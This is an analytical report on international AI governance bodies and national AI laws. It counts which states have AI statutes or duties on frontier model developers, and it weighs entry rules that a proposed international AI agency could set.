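On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with ten African and 12 Asian states, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. According to the Beijing news site Qianlong, eight more countries, including Togo, Tanzania, Viet Nam and Dominica, signed on 30 and 31 July, which brought the total to 37.

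*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, which coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. A government can take part in all of these without an AI statute.

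The list of signatories suggests that a lack of administrative capacity has not been a barrier so far. It includes Tanzania, for example, which had still not reported any chemical weapons law in 2025. But signing is an early step, and a state could face conditions when it ratifies or under rules the organisation adopts later.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. A state joins by signing a declaration, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the ninth signatory, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. By June 2026 the participants also included the EU, the Philippines and Costa Rica. The initiative still rested on declarations of principle, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

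That month 35 signatories endorsed a further declaration on AI, promising to promote regulation that favours innovation. Jacob Helberg, the American official who started the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A requirement to pass a frontier AI law would fit badly with that approach.

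A later text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, comes slightly closer to a legal demand. In it, ten participants reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). This wording implies that each state has such policies but leaves their content to the state. The participants also planned working groups, including one on policy frameworks, which could produce more specific expectations.

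### Where each plan puts the law

| Plan or body | Domestic law it wants | When | If the law is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Statutes that adopt the standards, and in the strict version trade bans too | Before certification | Certified states refuse its AI products and perhaps withhold chips |
| International AI Agency and chips agreement (Belfield) | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Before importing advanced chips | No advanced chips |
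| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | None named as a condition | Not before entry | Possibly less access to AI technology, computing or markets |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Powers to audit and pause development | After entry, by implication | The institute cannot stop a company |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Rules that stop firms from building superintelligence | After entry, by implication | The state risks a breach if a firm goes ahead |
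| Council of Europe convention | Legislative or other measures, according to risk | After entry | The state stays a party, in breach |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None apparent | Not at all so far | Nothing |
| Pax Silica | None apparent | Not at all so far | Nothing |

The Chinese and American initiatives may ask for so little partly because they compete for participants. XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that Helberg presents Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China "welcomes all parties" to its organisation. Kazakhstan has signed up to both initiatives. If either required a difficult law, a reluctant government could turn to the other. They also need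 such a law less, because neither was set up to stop its members from building dangerous AI.

The same rivalry would weaken a certification regime, because losing market access hurts a state only if the largest markets apply the rule together. If the United States and its partners closed their markets to uncertified AI and China did not, a state without a law could sell to China instead, just as countries outside the Kimberley Process went on trading diamonds with one another.

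## Which states could meet a national AI law requirement today, and who would be left out?

Few states could meet a strict requirement. By late 2026, at least 34 of the UN's 193 members had a general AI statute, but only the European Union's 27 members and South Korea clearly had a law that puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models. All 28 are high-income countries, and no company based in any of them has trained a frontier model. A rule that admitted only such states would leave out every poor country. It would also leave out the United States and, depending on the wording, China. Companies in those two countries build most of the leading models.

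### Four rungs

A national AI law requirement could ask for very different things, and the number of states it excludes depends on which. Four rungs cover most of the possibilities:

1. a named authority: the state has put a particular office in charge of AI;
2. an AI statute: it has a binding domestic law on AI;
3. developer duties: its law places duties, backed by penalties, on companies that develop frontier or general-purpose models;
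4. proven enforcement: it can show that officials apply those duties.

A general-purpose model, such as those behind today's chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into their own products. States do not always climb the rungs in order. Britain, for instance, has a well-known office for testing frontier models but no general AI statute.

### The EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The duties are heavier for models that carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, these duties have applied since August 2025 and include risk assessments and transparency disclosures. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it takes effect in every member country without a national statute.

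In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for similar duties in 18 countries, Taiwan and the EU, which they chose as places that matter for AI but host no frontier developer. They read the legal texts in force or proposed on 30 July 2026 and recorded every provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules that require providers to assess risks. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

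South Korea's AI Framework Act came into force in January 2026. It covers "AI business operators", which include developers and the firms that use their models. Both the Korean and the European laws provide for fines.

Schwab and colleagues found the most detailed safety measures in the EU's code of practice, but the code binds only the companies that sign it. They acknowledge that their method favours the EU because it is partly based on the EU's own definitions. They tried to offset this by using a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU AI Act does. Still, only 22% of the provisions in their data were in binding law.

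### Statutes that ask less of developers

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 imposes few obligations. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it in its *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* as light-touch regulation that encourages companies to cooperate with the government. Schwab and colleagues found no binding rules on general-purpose AI in Japan. An agency that asked only for "a national AI law" would probably have to accept Japan's.

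Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws in late 2025. Russia's law, No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, has been in force since 1 September, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. It is less clear whether any of the three laws puts duties on developers of general-purpose models.

Some poorer countries also have binding rules. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues' *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers AI laws and policies, and signs that governments were applying them, in 135 countries and territories from November 2023 to September 2025. When a policy in a developing country covered one of the index's topics, it was non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in developed countries.

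Peru and Kyrgyzstan are exceptions. A Peruvian decree of September 2025 bans manipulative and deceptive uses of AI and protects children and other vulnerable groups. Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code of 2025 requires risk assessments for AI systems and lets people appeal to a regulator or court against automated processing. Adams and colleagues gave Kyrgyzstan 55 points out of 100 for AI policy and South Korea 42, probably because their index gives more weight to broad coverage of rights and social issues than to control of powerful models.

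Whether Peru qualifies could depend on which rung is chosen. One of the forewords to the index calls Peru's AI law among the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the developing world. But Schwab and colleagues found that Peru has no legal definition of general-purpose AI and covers only one of their four areas, prohibitions and monitoring.

No low-income country seems to have an AI statute. Ethiopia comes close with a 2024 data protection law that requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people contest them. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil have bills, and Kenya's and Nigeria's would impose on providers some of the most demanding duties in Schwab and colleagues' sample. South Africa had no rules on general-purpose AI, and its government withdrew a draft national policy in April 2026.

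### China, the United States and Britain

China has no single AI law. It regulates through separate measures covering generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content and chatbots that imitate people. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) calls China the most extensive example of a country that binds AI firms through secondary legislation or amendments to existing laws. If the regime required a statute, China could fail because of the legal form of its rules, even though it regulates its AI companies more closely than most members would. The regime could avoid this problem by accepting regulations, as most control regimes do.

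The United States is a harder case. In July 2026 it had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Cullen International, and the federal government was discouraging states from passing their own. But Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts 27 AI-related laws that affect private firms, enacted in 14 states between 2023 and 2025. The only such federal law it lists is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

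California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to meeting a strict requirement. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Several leading developers are based in California. But a December 2025 executive order sought to limit state AI laws, so to join the agency, the federal government might have to rely on laws it has tried to override. The accord that the Associated Press reported six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and would not meet the requirement.

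Britain would also fail a strict test. Schwab and colleagues found no binding British rules on assessing systemic risk, and Britain defines general-purpose AI only in documents without legal force. Yet a December 2025 report by its AI Security Institute drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. British officials probably know more about these models than officials in most of the 28 countries that would qualify. But they lack authority, since almost no evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample has the power to act on its findings.

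### How many states reach each rung

The table counts UN members as of late 2026. The first number in each cell includes only clear cases, and the number in brackets is based on a looser reading. The income groups follow the World Bank's recent classifications, so a country near a boundary could change groups.

| What the state has | High-income | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle- and low-income | All |
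|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI statute | 30 (33) | 3 (6) | 1 (2) | 34 (41) |
| Duties on developers | 28 (30) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) | 28 (33) |
| Proven enforcement of those duties | None shown | None shown | None shown | None shown |

The 34 states with a statute are the EU members, South Korea, Japan, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Peru and Kyrgyzstan. The looser count adds seven that have binding rules on some aspect of AI, either in regulations or in laws on another subject: China, the United States, Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Uruguay and Ethiopia. Mexico and Uruguay, for example, regulate the algorithms that manage platform workers. For duties on developers, the looser count adds China, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the United States, which is included because of California's law.

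The table leaves out named authorities because nobody has counted them by income group. Adams and colleagues found independent bodies overseeing AI in 28 countries, but probably far more states could name an authority, because a government can give the job to a regulator it already has. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Nearly every member of the chemical weapons treaty has named a national authority.

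The count of statutes is a minimum because no tracker covers all 193 UN members. Adams and colleagues included about 130 members but none of the Pacific island states, and their data predate the laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia. IAPP's *Global AI Legislation Tracker* also covers only some countries, and notes that governments usually adopt a strategy or an ethics policy before legislating. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) includes only the G20 countries and counts narrow and broad laws equally.

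The count also depends heavily on definitions. According to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), an earlier edition of Stanford's index found that 32 countries had passed at least one AI-related law between 2016 and 2023. Its closeness to the 34 here is a coincidence, because the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act.

The figure of 28 for duties on developers is firmer, since such a law would have attracted attention from lawyers and the AI companies. It could still rise soon, because Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but adopt much of its law.

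### Is anyone enforcing these laws?

It is too early to tell whether AI laws will be enforced. In late 2026, the EU's duties on general-purpose models were little more than a year old, and under the AI Act's original timetable, providers of these models could not be fined until August 2026. South Korea's law had been in force for less than a year. An agency that required proof of enforcement before entry would therefore have had no members.

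Evidence on AI rules in general suggests that many governments would struggle to meet such a requirement. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mostly Chinese writing group, assessed 24 countries as of 31 August 2026, using public documents and 22 indicators. More than half of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only seven had such arrangements for the resources and organisation needed to carry out the rules, six for reporting incidents, and five for controls on deployment, such as the power to suspend a system.

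These 24 countries include most of the leading AI powers and were chosen partly because information about them was easy to find. The paper warns against applying its results to other countries. It also counts missing evidence as a "no", so the figures may understate what secretive governments do. High-income countries did clearly better than the rest, but upper-middle-income countries did about as well overall as the poorer group. The second result is weak because the poorer group was only Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

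Adams and colleagues used a looser test, counting any government activity that puts a policy into practice. They found such activity in 55% of cases, with 66% in developed countries and 45% in developing ones. Even these figures overstate enforcement, because the most common activity was training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had held. Only 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation, which suggests that, as with money laundering, officials have found it easier to adopt rules than to apply them.

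### Where the computing is

Large AI models need large data centres, which most countries probably lack. Stanford HAI counts AI supercomputers that are wholly or partly publicly owned, using data on the chip clusters that developers use to train advanced models. Its figures for 2025 are as follows.

| Region | State-backed AI supercomputers |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
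| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

China, North America, and Europe and Central Asia together have 170 of the 210. Private companies own most of the world's large AI clusters, so the table understates the American share in particular. The table gives no total for sub-Saharan Africa, where Cassava Technologies announced plans in March 2025 for the continent's first "AI factory".

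Nobody seems to have published a count of states that host no large AI site, but regional totals give a minimum number of states without a state-backed cluster. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 states and only eight such clusters, so at least 25 states there have none. The same calculation for the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia brings the minimum to more than 40 states, excluding sub-Saharan Africa. Some of these states may host private clusters, though the poorest are unlikely to.

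If a state's duties depended on what it hosts, these countries would have little to do. Members of the chemical weapons treaty, similarly, need extra powers only if they have plants to declare. These countries could name an authority, report each year that they have no site above a set size, and require anyone who plans to build one to notify the government first. They would need a full licensing law only once a project was approved, and the agency could require that law to be in place before the chips arrived.

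That last condition would matter because more countries are becoming hosts. OpenAI's Stargate project, which began in the United States, has partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. Only South Korea is among the 28 states with clear duties on developers. A scaled rule would put pressure on the Emirates and India, which can afford lawyers, before it required much of Malawi.

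The rule would have to cover companies as well as data centres, because a developer can register in one country and rent computing power in another. A state with no data centres but one ambitious start-up would therefore still need a law.

### The case for keeping states out, and the case against

One reason for a strict rule is to prevent havens. If the agency admits a state without a law, a developer could move there and train a model that would need a licence elsewhere. The agency's inspectors might discover the training, but no local official could order the company to stop.

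But excluding the state does not give it a law either. The developer could still move there, and the agency would have no right to ask questions there. Exclusion works against havens only if it makes them useless to developers, as Belfield's proposal to refuse advanced chips to uncertified states might do.

The poorest countries are also unlikely havens for frontier developers. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Countries with cheap energy and plenty of capital are more likely havens, and they could pass a law quickly if they wanted to. But if dangerous models came to need much less computing power, almost any country could be a haven.

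Another argument for strictness is that members without laws might weaken the agency's rules. If the agency decided by consensus, any of them could block a standard they found expensive to apply. The record of the Biological Weapons Convention makes this a serious concern.

Poor states might not be the ones to weaken the rules, though. Countries that host no AI developer bear many of the risks and receive few of the profits, which gives them a reason to want strict rules for others. Governments that want their own AI companies to win have at least as much reason to resist strict rules. The US government, which has tried to stop its own states from regulating AI, would be a more powerful opponent than any country that a strict rule would exclude for lack of capacity.

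Another argument against exclusion is legitimacy. Of the 11 states outside the Council of Europe that helped to negotiate its AI convention, five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries, according to Schwab and colleagues. None was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for the convention as observers only in 2025, after governments had agreed the text. An agency that began with the 28 states would represent an even narrower group of countries, and governments that had no part in writing its standards would have less reason to adopt them later.

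Some might turn instead to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 38 signatories by late 2026.

Exclusion could also cut states off from help. Robert Opp, the UN Development Programme's digital chief, argues in a foreword to the index that low scores often reflect a lack of money, infrastructure and technical expertise. If he is right, a strict rule would do the most harm under an agency that trained only its members.

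Vilas Dhar, the president of an American foundation, disagrees about the cause in another foreword to the same index. He thinks governments in developing countries have the legal skill but lack bargaining power, because they depend on technology and capital from abroad. Peru's law supports his view, although one country is not enough to settle the question. If he is right, drafting help will achieve little, but membership could still be useful. A government that fears losing investment to its neighbours can regulate more safely if they adopt the same rules at the same time.

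Some supporters of a small, strict agency might reply that it could govern the leading developers without the United States, because American companies want to sell in Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this. One side points out that a company can keep the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to its European customers. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for measures that change how a company trains a model than for those that only require a report, and it holds only while companies think the European market is worth the effort of complying.

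### Four rules applied to the count

The table shows what four possible entry rules would have meant in late 2026.

| Rule | States that would qualify | States left out |
|---|---|---|
| A law with duties on developers before entry | 28, or up to 33 on the looser reading | Britain, India, all of Africa and, on the strict reading, the United States and China |
| A named authority before entry, and a law by a set date | Nearly all | Almost none at first, then any that miss the date, if the agency enforces it |
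| Duties scaled to the computing a state hosts | Most states with no large site, and hosts that have a full law | Hosts without a full law, such as Britain |
| Regional law accepted in place of a national one | The 27 EU members, under any of the other rules | No additional states |

If states had to pass the law before joining, the agency's members would have rules for frontier developers but no such developers to apply them to. A weaker requirement that accepted any AI statute would admit 34 states, including Japan, whose law requires very little of companies, but would still exclude Britain.

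Almost no state would be excluded if joining required only a national authority, with legislation due by a later deadline. Many states could miss that deadline, though. If they legislated as slowly as they did under the chemical weapons treaty, only about a third would have adequate laws after six years. AI laws may come faster, as cybercrime laws did. Whether the United States met the deadline would depend on Congress, which was late in passing the chemical weapons law.

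If a country's duties depended on how much computing it hosted, most of the burden would fall on the countries whose laws matter most. The United States and China would need full laws, while a small island state could join with a short declaration. The agency would need a reliable register of large sites, including private ones, and would have to review its size threshold as training methods changed. If even the lightest version required an act of parliament, some small states would probably take decades to pass it, as several have with the chemical weapons ban. A government declaration would avoid the need for legislation until someone wanted to build a data centre in the country.

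The other rules would each need a clause accepting regional law. France and Germany, for example, have no binding domestic definition of general-purpose AI and rely on the AI Act. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, but it complements the Act rather than replacing it. If the agency insisted on a national statute, only one of the 28 clear cases, South Korea, would remain.

The European Commission also supervises the providers of general-purpose models, so Malta does not need its own experts on frontier models. No other region appears to have a comparable binding AI law. The African Union named AI a strategic priority in May 2025, but that creates no duties for companies. The six Caribbean states that share an aviation regulator could pass laws to set up a joint AI office in the same way.
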